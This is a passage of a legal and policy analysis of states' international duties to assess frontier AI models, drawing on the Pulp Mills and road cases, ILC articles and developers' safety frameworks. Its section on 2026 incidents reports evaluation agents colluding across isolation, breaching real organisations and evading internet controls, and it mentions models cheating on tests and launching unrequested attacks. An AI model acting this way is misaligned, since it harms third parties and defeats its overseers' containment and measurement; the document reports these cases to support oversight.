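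Measured capability tracks the danger more closely. Testers can record how much a model improves a non-expert's results on one step in making a pathogen, or whether it can break into a computer network without help. Most of these results exist only once training is under way or finished, so before then an assessor has to forecast them from the developer's previous model and from how abilities have grown with compute. The forecast may be wrong, and later tests may understate the model's abilities if testers do not try hard enough to draw them out.

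How widely a company deploys a model corresponds to the road's distance from the river. It may keep the model for its own staff, sell access through a monitored service, or publish the files for anyone to download. It can shut down a service but cannot recall published files, so the same model calls for a more thorough assessment if the company intends to publish it. The vulnerability of other countries also matters, because an attack on an old, poorly defended power grid could do more harm than the same attack on a modern one.

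A model's reach also raises the problem of misuse, since most people who might do harm with it are strangers to its developer. The Court counted storms as a reason to expect more harm from the road, and an assessor could count foreseeable criminals in the same way. The International Law Commission's commentary is less helpful, because it requires the harm to flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. It explains that stockpiling weapons does not itself lead to their use in war, although the explosives may blow up by accident. By that reasoning, a criminal's use of a model resembles the use of the weapons, and a model's escape from its developer's control resembles the accident, except that software lacks the physical quality that makes explosives dangerous. This is a serious objection to applying the Commission's articles directly to AI, so a claimant would do better to rely on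 the Court's customary rule, despite its references to the environment, and borrow only the Commission's method of measuring risk.

### Combining probability and harm

The International Law Commission defines the risk that triggers its articles as the "combined effect" of an accident's probability and the injury it would cause. This covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. It excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise the duties would apply to virtually any activity. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial.

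Suppose that one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a million deaths abroad, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to ten. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them, which gives the expected number of deaths:

- 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 for the first model;
- 1/10 × 10 = 1 for the second.

On this reading, the first model deserves much more study, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Both models probably exceed the Commission's threshold, the first because a million deaths would be a disaster by any standard, and the second because ten deaths are clearly significant and a 1 in 10 chance is far from "very low". A 1 in a million chance of ten deaths would fall below the threshold.

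The Commission did not say that the two quantities should be multiplied, and there are good reasons not to rely on the product alone. The first is that nobody knows the small probability accurately. If the true chance of the disaster is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths falls from 100 to 1, the same as for the second model. Testing could hardly settle which figure is right. Being 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and nobody can run trials of a real pandemic. An assessment should give a range and explain the reasoning behind it, because a single figure would look more precise than the evidence allows.

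Small risks also add up. If developers released 100 models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 100. Assessors looking at one model at a time could correctly rate each risk as remote without considering the total risk to the states that could be harmed.

Ranking risks by expected deaths can also mislead in the other direction. An assessor who followed the ranking strictly would spend nearly all the effort on the million-death case and very little on the ten-death case, which is a thousand times more likely and may be much easier to prevent. Expected deaths also don't show who bears the risk. The host state may gain most of the income from a model while other countries suffer most of the deaths, and compensation would do little for a country that had lost a large part of its population. The Commission preferred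 prevention because compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroyed.

### One training run and three assessments

Imagine a state that hosts a training run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the American threshold. In tests, the company's previous model gave people measurable help with steps in making a pathogen, and the company plans to offer the new model worldwide. The state might accept any one of these documents:

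- a two-page statement, made before training, that the company has considered the risks and finds them acceptable;
- a detailed report, also made before training, that covers only the risks listed in the state's statute;
- a full report that the company finishes after training but before release.

A foreign government then brings a claim before a court that has jurisdiction. The table shows how each condition in paragraph 205 applies to the three documents.

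| Condition in paragraph 205 | Two-page statement | Report on the statute's risks | Full report after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation or a permit sets the content | Met if either asks for the statement | Met | Met if either asks for the report |
| Regard to nature and magnitude | Probably not met | Probably met for the listed risks | Met |
| Regard to likely adverse impact | Probably not met | Depends on whether the list includes pathogens | Met |
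| Due diligence in conducting the assessment | Probably not met | Doubtful if the report omits known test results | Probably met |
| Assessment before implementation | Met | Met | Not met if training counts as implementation |
| Continuous monitoring | Still to be done | Still to be done | Still to be done |

The two-page statement would probably fail because it shows no regard for the size of the project or its likely effects. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay in May 2003 sent the river commission, CARU, only a public-release summary of the ENCE mill assessment. CARU considered it inadequate and asked twice for more, but Uruguay authorised the mill that October without complying. The International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had failed to inform CARU. The parallel is imperfect, because the river treaty required this information and the summary was based on a full assessment. However, CARU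 needed the information only for a preliminary check, which is much less demanding than a full assessment, and a summary was not enough even for that.

The state's best defence would be to produce the test records and forecasts that the company relied on, if they dated from before training. A short statement backed by a substantial file might be enough. If the two pages were all that existed, the claimant would have a strong case, although no claimant has yet won such a case.

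The report limited to the statute's risks is a much closer case. The state would point out that paragraph 205 allows it to set the content by legislation, and that the company obeyed the legislation. The claimant would reply that paragraph 205 refers to the content required "in each case", whereas a closed list of risks is the same for every model, and that in Pulp Mills Uruguay could not use its own law to excuse failing to notify Argentina in time.

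The result would probably depend on which risks the statute lists. A statute like California's includes help with biological weapons, so a report under it would cover the pathogen risk. The report could still omit a cyberattack that might kill ten hospital patients, because ten deaths fall below the Californian threshold. A judge would probably see this as a gap in an otherwise adequate assessment. A statute concerned mainly with unlawful content, like China's rules, would allow the report to omit the one grave danger that the previous model's tests had revealed. That report would more likely than not fail for disregarding the likely adverse impact. But the claimant would first have to prove that the new model posed a significant risk. In 2015 the judges did not rule on the adequacy of Nicaragua's study, because they had found no significant risk.

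The full report would satisfy every condition except possibly the one on timing, where the legal authority against the state is strongest. Costa Rica lost because its studies of the road came too late. But those studies assessed damage already done, whereas a report finished before release can assess the harm customers might cause. The outcome therefore depends on whether training and release count as one project or two.

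In *Pulp Mills*, the Court treated preliminary work on the site as part of the mill's construction, and the use of river water as part of its commissioning, with no separate referral to CARU needed. If training and release are likewise stages of one project, the assessment was due before training. But the Court also held that Uruguay should have informed CARU of both the mill and the port terminal next to it, and a host state could argue that release is a separate project, like the terminal.

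The type of danger may be a better guide than these comparisons. If thieves could steal the model's files during development, or the model could escape control while the company tests it, people abroad are at risk before release. The report comes too late for those dangers and would probably fail, but it comes in time for misuse by customers. A state could avoid the dispute by requiring a forecast before training and a second report, with measured results, before release.

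Monitoring remains necessary whichever document the state accepts. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and adds that new scientific knowledge can reveal a weakness that was already there. Such discoveries are common with AI models, because users keep finding new ways to make a model do things its developer tried to prevent. A company that runs a model as a service can watch for this, but one that has published the model's files mostly cannot. A state that allows publication without a monitoring plan would therefore have difficulty meeting the monitoring requirement, and should insist on a more thorough assessment beforehand.

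### A state with no law

A host state with no statute, permit procedure or assessment would be in the worst position. If the claimant proved that the model carried a significant risk, the judgment against Costa Rica would be a direct precedent against that state.

A host state's lawyers might say that the government enforced all the laws it had. Britain made a similar argument after the American Civil War. It had been neutral, but a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that attacked the Union's merchant fleet for the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The arbitrators did not accept this definition because it seemed to overlook a neutral state's duty "to amend its laws when they were insufficient".

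The International Law Commission cites the case in its commentary, together with the 1986 pollution of the Rhine by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz. Switzerland acknowledged that it had not taken due care to prevent the accident by regulating the industry adequately. In the Commission's view, a state must also take steps to identify which activities are dangerous, and must keep doing so. A government that never asked what its AI companies were training could not use ignorance as a defence.

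A state that lacks a statute is not necessarily in breach, however. In 2015 the Court described a preliminary assessment as only "one of the ways" a state can find out whether a project is risky, so it did not insist on a particular form. The United Kingdom could therefore present its AI Security Institute's voluntary tests as its assessment, if they covered the relevant danger and came early enough. It would have no such tests to present for a company that refused to co-operate.

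### How a thin assessment can remove the duty to notify

The 2015 judgment gives a host state a reason to prefer a thin assessment. Under paragraph 104, a state must notify and consult its neighbour if the assessment "confirms" a risk of significant harm. A thin assessment is less likely to confirm such a risk. If it does not, the judgment, read literally, requires no notification, and the other state may never learn that it had something to contest.

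In the road case, the International Court of Justice declared that Costa Rica had breached its duty to make an assessment, so it declined to examine whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. A state that has already failed to make a proper assessment seems to risk little more by not notifying its neighbour.

A host state also saves time if its assessment identifies no risk. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's text requires a state that has found a risk to send its neighbour the assessment and the technical information behind it, and to delay its decision on authorisation for up to six months while it waits for a reply. The articles are not binding, but a delay of that length would matter to a company that expects its rivals to release new models in the meantime.

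The objective definition of risk weakens this incentive but does not remove it. A court can decide that a model was dangerous, whatever the assessment concluded, and find that the state failed to assess it properly. But this review may come years after the release, whereas notification is meant to let the other state influence the project while the developer can still change it.

Donoghue saw the difficulty and rejected the literal reading. She pointed out that the majority gave no reasons for its formula, and that neither country had offered direct evidence of what states do in practice. Each wanted to hold the other to a duty to notify, so neither had a reason to mention practice inconsistent with that duty. They also disagreed about when the duty arises. Nicaragua argued that it arises only when an assessment indicates that significant harm is likely, while Costa Rica suggested that notice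 might be due before the assessment.

In Donoghue's view, due diligence determines when a state must notify and what it must disclose. Notice may therefore be due before the assessment, as the Espoo Convention already requires, and consultation may cover how to carry out the assessment and how vulnerable the other state's environment is. On this approach, a host state cannot avoid notification by commissioning a study that finds no risk, because failing to ask the countries at risk would itself be evidence that it had not been diligent.

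Her answer is persuasive, particularly for AI, but it is one judge's opinion and the majority's wording still stands. It also makes the duty less predictable, because a government cannot know in advance at what point a court will decide it should have notified its neighbours. *Pulp Mills* gives her view some support. In that case the International Court of Justice said that notification under the river treaty let the other state take part in "ensuring that the assessment is complete". A neighbour cannot do that if it hears about the project only after the assessment has confirmed a risk.

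A host state that is unsure whom to notify, because a model available worldwide could affect almost every country, could send all governments a note with the assessment attached. This would take very little effort. The International Law Commission lets a state choose how to inform others, normally through diplomatic channels, and expects it to notify any country it later finds to be at risk. The developer's system card alone would probably not be enough, because in *Pulp Mills* information from the companies did not replace notice from the state.

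A state that has received no notice can also ask for it under Article 11 of the Commission's text, if it has reasonable grounds for fearing significant harm. A host state that refuses must explain why in a documented reply. Even if the host state did not reply, a request sent before training would alert it to a specific danger. If the host state then accepted an assessment that omitted that danger, it would find it much harder to claim that a careful government could have missed it.

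## Can a host state rely on a developer's assessment of its own model?

A host state may let a developer assess its own model, because customary international law does not require an independent assessor. But the state owes the duty of prevention, so it cannot simply adopt the developer's conclusion. Someone acting for the state has to examine the assessment and judge whether it is right. An assessment made or controlled by a party that gains from a favourable result is therefore lawful only as a first step.

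### Who assessed the mill at Fray Bentos

Botnia prepared the assessment of its own pulp mill, using its own computer model of the river, and submitted it to DINAMA, Uruguay's environmental agency. Argentina's 2006 application to the International Court of Justice referred to a duty to prepare a "full and objective" study. The Court did not treat Botnia's authorship as a defect. It asked whether Uruguay had exercised due diligence in conducting the assessment, so it held the state answerable for work a company had done.

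DINAMA's review changed the authorisation because the agency did not accept everything the company told it. It objected to any increase in the river's phosphorus, "even in cases in which the increase is considered insignificant by the company", and insisted that Botnia compensate for what it added. The ministry wrote this requirement into the authorisation, and the Court later counted the compensation in Uruguay's favour.

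The Court also relied on EcoMetrix, the consultancy that studied the mill for the International Finance Corporation (IFC) and monitored it after it opened. EcoMetrix did not work for Botnia, but the IFC was a lender to the project and so had a financial interest in the mill. Argentina argued that an independent author must have no personal interest in the outcome and must not be a government employee. The Court found it unnecessary to decide whether EcoMetrix met this test.

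In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice could avoid deciding whether a host state can rely on a developer's assessment, because several parties had measured the same river. After the mill opened, Uruguay's environmental regulator, DINAMA, took samples at 16 sites without the involvement of Botnia, the mill's operator, and Uruguay's water utility tested the intake for the town's drinking water. Botnia monitored four sites and its own effluent, while Argentine scientists sampled ten sites on their side. A judge who distrusted the company's figures could compare them with three other sets. Frontier AI models have no comparable independent measurements, because the developer runs most of the tests and outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

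### The state's own conclusion

The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on its draft articles lets each state decide who conducts an assessment. It notes that operators normally do so, following guidelines that the state sets. The Commission presumes that the state will designate an authority, "whether or not governmental", to evaluate the assessment on the government's behalf, and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A host state could therefore appoint a private laboratory to review a developer's assessment, but the state would remain responsible for the laboratory's conclusions even if the review was careless.

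"Presumed" is a weak word, and the articles are not binding, but other parts of the commentary support the same reading. When a state notifies a neighbour of a risk, the Commission expects it to send both the raw data and the analysis it used to determine the risk. A government that had read only the developer's summary would have no analysis of its own to send.

The Commission measures due diligence by the care expected of a "good Government", with enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. It expects more from states with developed economies, and it requires every state to keep up with changes in technology. Governments that host frontier developers would therefore struggle to argue that the subject was too difficult for them. The Commission would also place more of the burden of proving compliance on the host state than on the complaining state. The Court did not go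 that far in 2010, so a claimant who cited the passage could not be sure the Court would follow it.

A host state would probably rely on a different passage. Where private companies conduct an activity, the Commission says, the state need not get involved in operational issues, and its obligation is limited to establishing a regulatory framework and applying it. The state could argue that it had passed a law requiring developers to assess their models and had enforced it. But a state can hardly apply such a law without checking whether the assessments are any good. The Commission also says that a state must take "a responsible and active role" in regulating dangerous activities.

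Publication by the developer does not help the state much either. The International Court of Justice held that information from the mill companies could not replace Uruguay's duty to inform the river commission. It drew on its 2008 judgment in a case between Djibouti and France, where a treaty required France to give reasons for refusing legal assistance. The Court had held that France would not meet that duty if Djibouti learned the reasons through the press. Both cases concerned treaty duties to pass on information, not the quality of an assessment, but they make it difficult for a government to argue that a developer's public system card can replace the government's own work.

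### How accurate past assessments were

Environmental predictions are easier to test than predictions about AI, because someone can return to the river or the mine and measure what happened, but few people have done so. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, refers to only a handful of studies that tried to verify predictions.

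*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley 1991) was the first audit on a national scale. It reviewed 181 impact statements, while earlier audits had covered four in the United Kingdom and 29 in the United States, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. Buckley excluded the many vague statements in them and calculated how accurate each scientifically testable prediction had been. Accuracy averaged 44 per cent across these predictions, with a standard error of 5 points. This does not mean that 44 per cent of them came true.

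Predictions that understated the damage were on average 33 per cent accurate, against 53 per cent for those that matched or overstated it. The overall average was 44 per cent, so if these two groups make up the whole sample, about 45 per cent of the predictions must have understated the damage.

Later British results look better. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to check 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could audit only 488, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the effect depended on time. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 per cent of those audited but fewer than half of all the predictions. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. Their 79 per cent is not comparable with Buckley's 44 per cent, because they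 sorted predictions into categories while Buckley measured the size of the error.

Neither audit compared developers' assessments with outsiders', so neither measures the effect of a conflict of interest. They show how wrong honest experts can be, even in a field with established methods, and how hard vague predictions are to check. A state reviewing an AI assessment could therefore ask the developer for predictions that later events could prove wrong. For example, the developer could predict that outside testers will get past the safeguards in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, instead of saying that "the safeguards are robust", which no result could disprove.

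### What happens when the firm pays the checker

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment on this system, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The sample contained 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes. Factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

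The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other 233 plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent agencies to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that under the new system auditors reported more truthfully, far fewer plants received a false certificate of compliance, and plants cut their emissions. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which change mattered most, but it does show that being a separate firm is not enough to make an auditor independent.

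Gujarat's plants were ordinary factories under a weak regulator, and an auditor there could probably alter a figure without anyone noticing. An AI evaluator with a public reputation has more to lose, but the arrangement is similar where a developer chooses the evaluator, sets the terms of access and can decline to hire it again. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) observes that verifying frontier systems falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators contracted to test the final products, and that competition rewards companies for advancing capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work.

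### Judgements inside an AI assessment

The results of an AI test can depend heavily on choices that a reader never sees. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

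The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same test runs of the same model. METR said its June figures were not robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had no model to sell and published all three figures. A developer that ran the same test could defend any one of them, and a government that received only the lowest would have no reason to suspect there were others. A reviewer therefore needs the scoring rules and the results under other reasonable rules, as well as the headline figure.

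Expert judgement matters even more for weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The company chose the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided what the results meant. Such a verdict can leave out important information. Anthropic also judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the same threshold, but wrote in its system card that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

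The two statements are consistent, because a model may help a capable group a great deal without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic also deserves credit for disclosing the unfavourable fact. But a foreign health ministry would care about the uplift however the company classified it, so a state that recorded only whether a model had crossed the threshold would leave out the information its neighbours most need.

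Developers have sometimes published the assessment late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In each case the company decided what kind of release it was making, and therefore whether it owed the public a report. California law now requires a report by the time a frontier model is released, which removes much of that choice for the largest developers but does not make the report's contents more reliable.

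### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 raised a more basic doubt about whether developers could keep a model contained while they tested it. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR, which later investigated, the roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scoring them.

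Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood, a research group that works on AI safety, published detailed reports on 26 August.

Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. In one case, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the evaluations had been misconfigured, which suggests its staff had believed the models could not reach real targets. At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the public disclosure. The company reported a fourth incident in September.

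On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened during training, which most assessment laws cover lightly or not at all. OpenAI stopped the affected run, made the incident public within five days and paused other work with its most capable models.

These incidents do not show that the companies' published conclusions about weapons or other dangers were wrong. Both companies also disclosed embarrassing facts, some of which outsiders might never have learned otherwise. But experienced teams were wrong several times about whether a test environment was connected to real systems, which is much easier to determine than whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A state therefore needs some reason beyond a developer's confidence to accept the developer's word on the harder question.

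### The developers' case for judging themselves

Developers have a serious argument for assessing their own models. Only they hold the unreleased versions of a model, the records of its training and the logs of its use. Their staff know best how to draw out its abilities, so a less skilled outside team may miss a danger and give false reassurance. Giving more people access to the model's files or to the results of a weapons test also increases the risk of theft or leaks.

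This argument supports letting developers run tests, as environmental law already lets operators do, but not letting them make the final judgment. Botnia knew its mill better than DINAMA did, yet the agency could still see that the river had too much phosphorus. A state can require access by law and hire people with the necessary skills. It can also require reviewers to examine sensitive material on the company's premises, as Illinois's audit statute allows.

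A developer with the skill and access to assess its own model may also be reluctant to look for problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research that partly attributes the Fukushima disaster to a habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" in the Japanese nuclear industry, which had formal procedures for managing risk. The operators were well placed to know about the dangers, but outsiders with less knowledge and no stake in the answer might have pressed harder.

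Weak outside testing can give false reassurance, which is a reason to combine it with the developer's own testing. If the developer and an outside reviewer both try to make a model do something dangerous, the state can rely on whichever finds more. If the reviewer misses something, that then does no harm unless officials treat the reviewer's result as proof of safety.

### Embedded evaluators, public institutes and audits

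In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, before a system card exists, and see which tests the company had dropped or repeated. They might also have noticed that a test environment was open.

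If outside evaluators have access only because a company has promised it, the company decides whom to admit and may not invite back an evaluator who causes trouble. The Gujarat experiment exposed the same weakness. A host state could correct this by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on all developers and requiring them to report to an official. Under the International Law Commission's approach, they could then serve as the state's designated authority, and the state would be responsible for their conclusions.

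Government institutes do not depend on developers for their income. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This shows that a public body can find and publish unwelcome results about a leading model. But the institute tests by agreement, so a developer that expected a bad result could refuse.

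A government institute also looks less neutral from abroad than it does at home. The host state collects taxes from the developer, may buy its models for its armed forces and may want its industry to stay ahead. Argentina's definition of an independent expert excluded government employees. To help other governments trust its review, a host state could invite their experts to take part, or give them the data to repeat the analysis, as Argentine scientists could do on their side of the river.

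Audits offer a third kind of check. Kierans and colleagues propose requiring developers to document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor, who would protect trade secrets. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a software standard requires records that let authorities trace the software through its whole life cycle. Kierans and colleagues think industry opposition would defeat a rule requiring certification before a company could operate. They suggest rewarding certified developers with a cap on liability like the one American law gives nuclear operators.

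Offering developers a liability cap as a reward would be awkward for a state concerned about harm abroad. The cap makes developers more willing to open their records, but it could leave foreign victims with less compensation after a disaster. The certificate would also be worth little if developers chose and paid their auditors. Kierans and colleagues also cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats lacked one. By the same reasoning, an auditor would need to check more than whether a developer does what its rivals do.

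### The minimum a reviewing state must add

No international court has found a state in breach for relying on an operator's assessment. The minimum therefore has to come from the Court's statement that due diligence includes administrative control over private operators, from the International Law Commission's commentary and from what Uruguay did in practice. On that basis, a host state should do at least the following before it lets a developer release a frontier model:

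- name an authority that answers to the state and has enough expertise to find errors in the developer's tests;
- obtain the underlying results, the scoring rules and any known incidents, because a summary may hide the choices that produced it;
- repeat or directly observe the tests on which the finding of acceptable risk depends;
- record its own conclusion about harm to other states, with reasons, and change the conditions of release if it disagrees with the developer;
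- keep checking after release, using some information that does not come from the developer.

The second and fourth items have the firmest support, since a state cannot accept responsibility for a conclusion it never reached or send a neighbour an analysis it never made. The third goes beyond anything the Commission wrote, but the argument for it is that Uruguay and Argentina could both measure the river, whereas a frontier model's most important results usually come from a single source. A state could reasonably do less for a model much less capable than those already on the market. The review would have to begin before release for dangers that can arise during training, such as theft or loss of control.

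The European Union comes closest to this minimum because its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, though it is not required to do so for every model. California, New York and Illinois collect information and punish false statements, but none of them requires an official to decide whether a developer's assessment is correct. If a model assessed under those laws harmed another country, the United States could show that it had required an assessment, but it would have more difficulty showing that anyone acting for it had checked that assessment.

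## Could developers' safety frameworks serve as the benchmark?

A host state could use a developer's safety framework as a minimum standard for that developer and as evidence of which safeguards are practicable. It could not safely treat compliance with the framework as a full defence, because the company that writes a framework also interprets it, decides whether it has complied and can change the text. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice used an outside standard over which the mill's operator had no such control, the European Commission's document on best available techniques (BAT) in the pulp and paper industry.

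### Four tests from the pulp mill case

The Court did not explain what qualified the BAT document as a measure of Uruguay's care. Four of its features probably account for it, and each can serve as a test of an AI framework:

- a body other than the operator made it;
- both parties accepted it;
- it was specific enough to measure a mill against;
- people outside the company could check the mill's performance with data.

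SEPA, Scotland's environmental regulator, describes the Commission's document as the result of an exchange of information between EU member states and industry. The Commission now also consults environmental organisations through a formal forum, and in 2013 it published the forum's opinion on the revised pulp and paper document. So a benchmark can draw on what companies know, as long as no company can write or amend it alone.

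Acceptance mattered because the judges then did not have to decide whether the document would have counted against an unwilling state. In a dispute over AI, the two governments may not agree on any document. A more realistic test is whether the host state has adopted the text in a law or permit, as Uruguay had, because it could then hardly deny the text's relevance.

A benchmark can be specific without being checkable. The BAT document gave figures for discharges per tonne of pulp, which people outside Botnia could help verify by sampling. If only Botnia had been able to observe these discharges, the Court would have had to take the company's word. But the Court did not make any of these four features a legal requirement, so a text that lacks one may still be useful evidence.

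### How a framework works, from threshold to publication

The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). All three start from capability thresholds.

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

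Anthropic's framework sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that helps people with basic technical training make known types and one for AI that replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks, so a government worried about attacks on its power grid would find a relevant threshold in OpenAI's framework but not in Anthropic's.

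The thresholds are also set for much larger harms than those customary law covers. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms, but ten deaths abroad would clearly be significant in law and still fall far below this framework's threshold.

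The company then tests the model. OpenAI runs automated evaluations and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model has reached a threshold. It tests a version that rarely refuses requests, using the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Staff send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can order deeper work such as laboratory studies. The scores alone do not determine the outcome, because the group also uses "holistic judgment". Anthropic does not name the decisive tests in advance, saying that nobody can yet do so in detail.

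The next step is to strengthen the safeguards. At the High level, OpenAI must have them in place before release. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework does not say what those safeguards are. Anthropic promises to maintain its current protections against weapons misuse, which include automatic filters on users' requests and the model's answers. For more dangerous capabilities, it mostly describes the argument a developer should be able to make for safety and does not list controls.

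Company leaders make the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create. Google DeepMind added a section on governance in April 2026, but a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Google DeepMind commits to involving outsiders "where required or appropriate".

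Finally, the company publishes some account of its assessment. OpenAI promises to release its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent an outside researcher from judging the conclusions. A model that could replace weapons experts would not trigger this duty by itself, though the Trust can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and reputation.

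### What outside comparisons found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers. METR has a stake in such policies, having introduced the idea in 2023, but its comparison shows the basic design has spread well beyond the company that first adopted it. Developers generally set capability thresholds, protect the model's files from theft, restrict release and describe conditions for stopping. METR also found intentions to explore oversight by boards or third parties, and provisions for updating the policies as understanding improves. The comparison lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

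Safety frameworks with similar headings can contain very different promises. To help governments and the public compare them, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, broken down into 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The paper includes a sample grading to show how the rubric works.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used a more detailed method. It scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from established risk management, including practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent.

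These scores do not measure how safe the companies are, because a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria are also open to dispute, since a frontier model, unlike a nuclear plant, has no known design. But the 52 per cent figure shows that if a state built a benchmark from industry practice, even a composite of the best clauses would fall far short of what the graders expect of other dangerous industries. The scores date from 2025, so they do not cover the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks.

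### What a framework can prove

The argument for using frameworks anyway starts from the 2025 climate opinion, which allows non-binding standards to inform due diligence. Frameworks adopted by a dozen leading companies are at least evidence of industry practice, and legislators have already drawn on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws of California and New York and for the EU's rules.

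A framework can also establish what a developer, and the state supervising it, had reason to foresee. A company that publishes a threshold for automated cyberattacks cannot easily claim later that nobody could have anticipated them. Its government would also find this hard to claim, because the document is public and in some states a regulator enforces it. This may be a framework's most valuable use for a foreign claimant, who otherwise has to prove foreseeability without access to the company's files.

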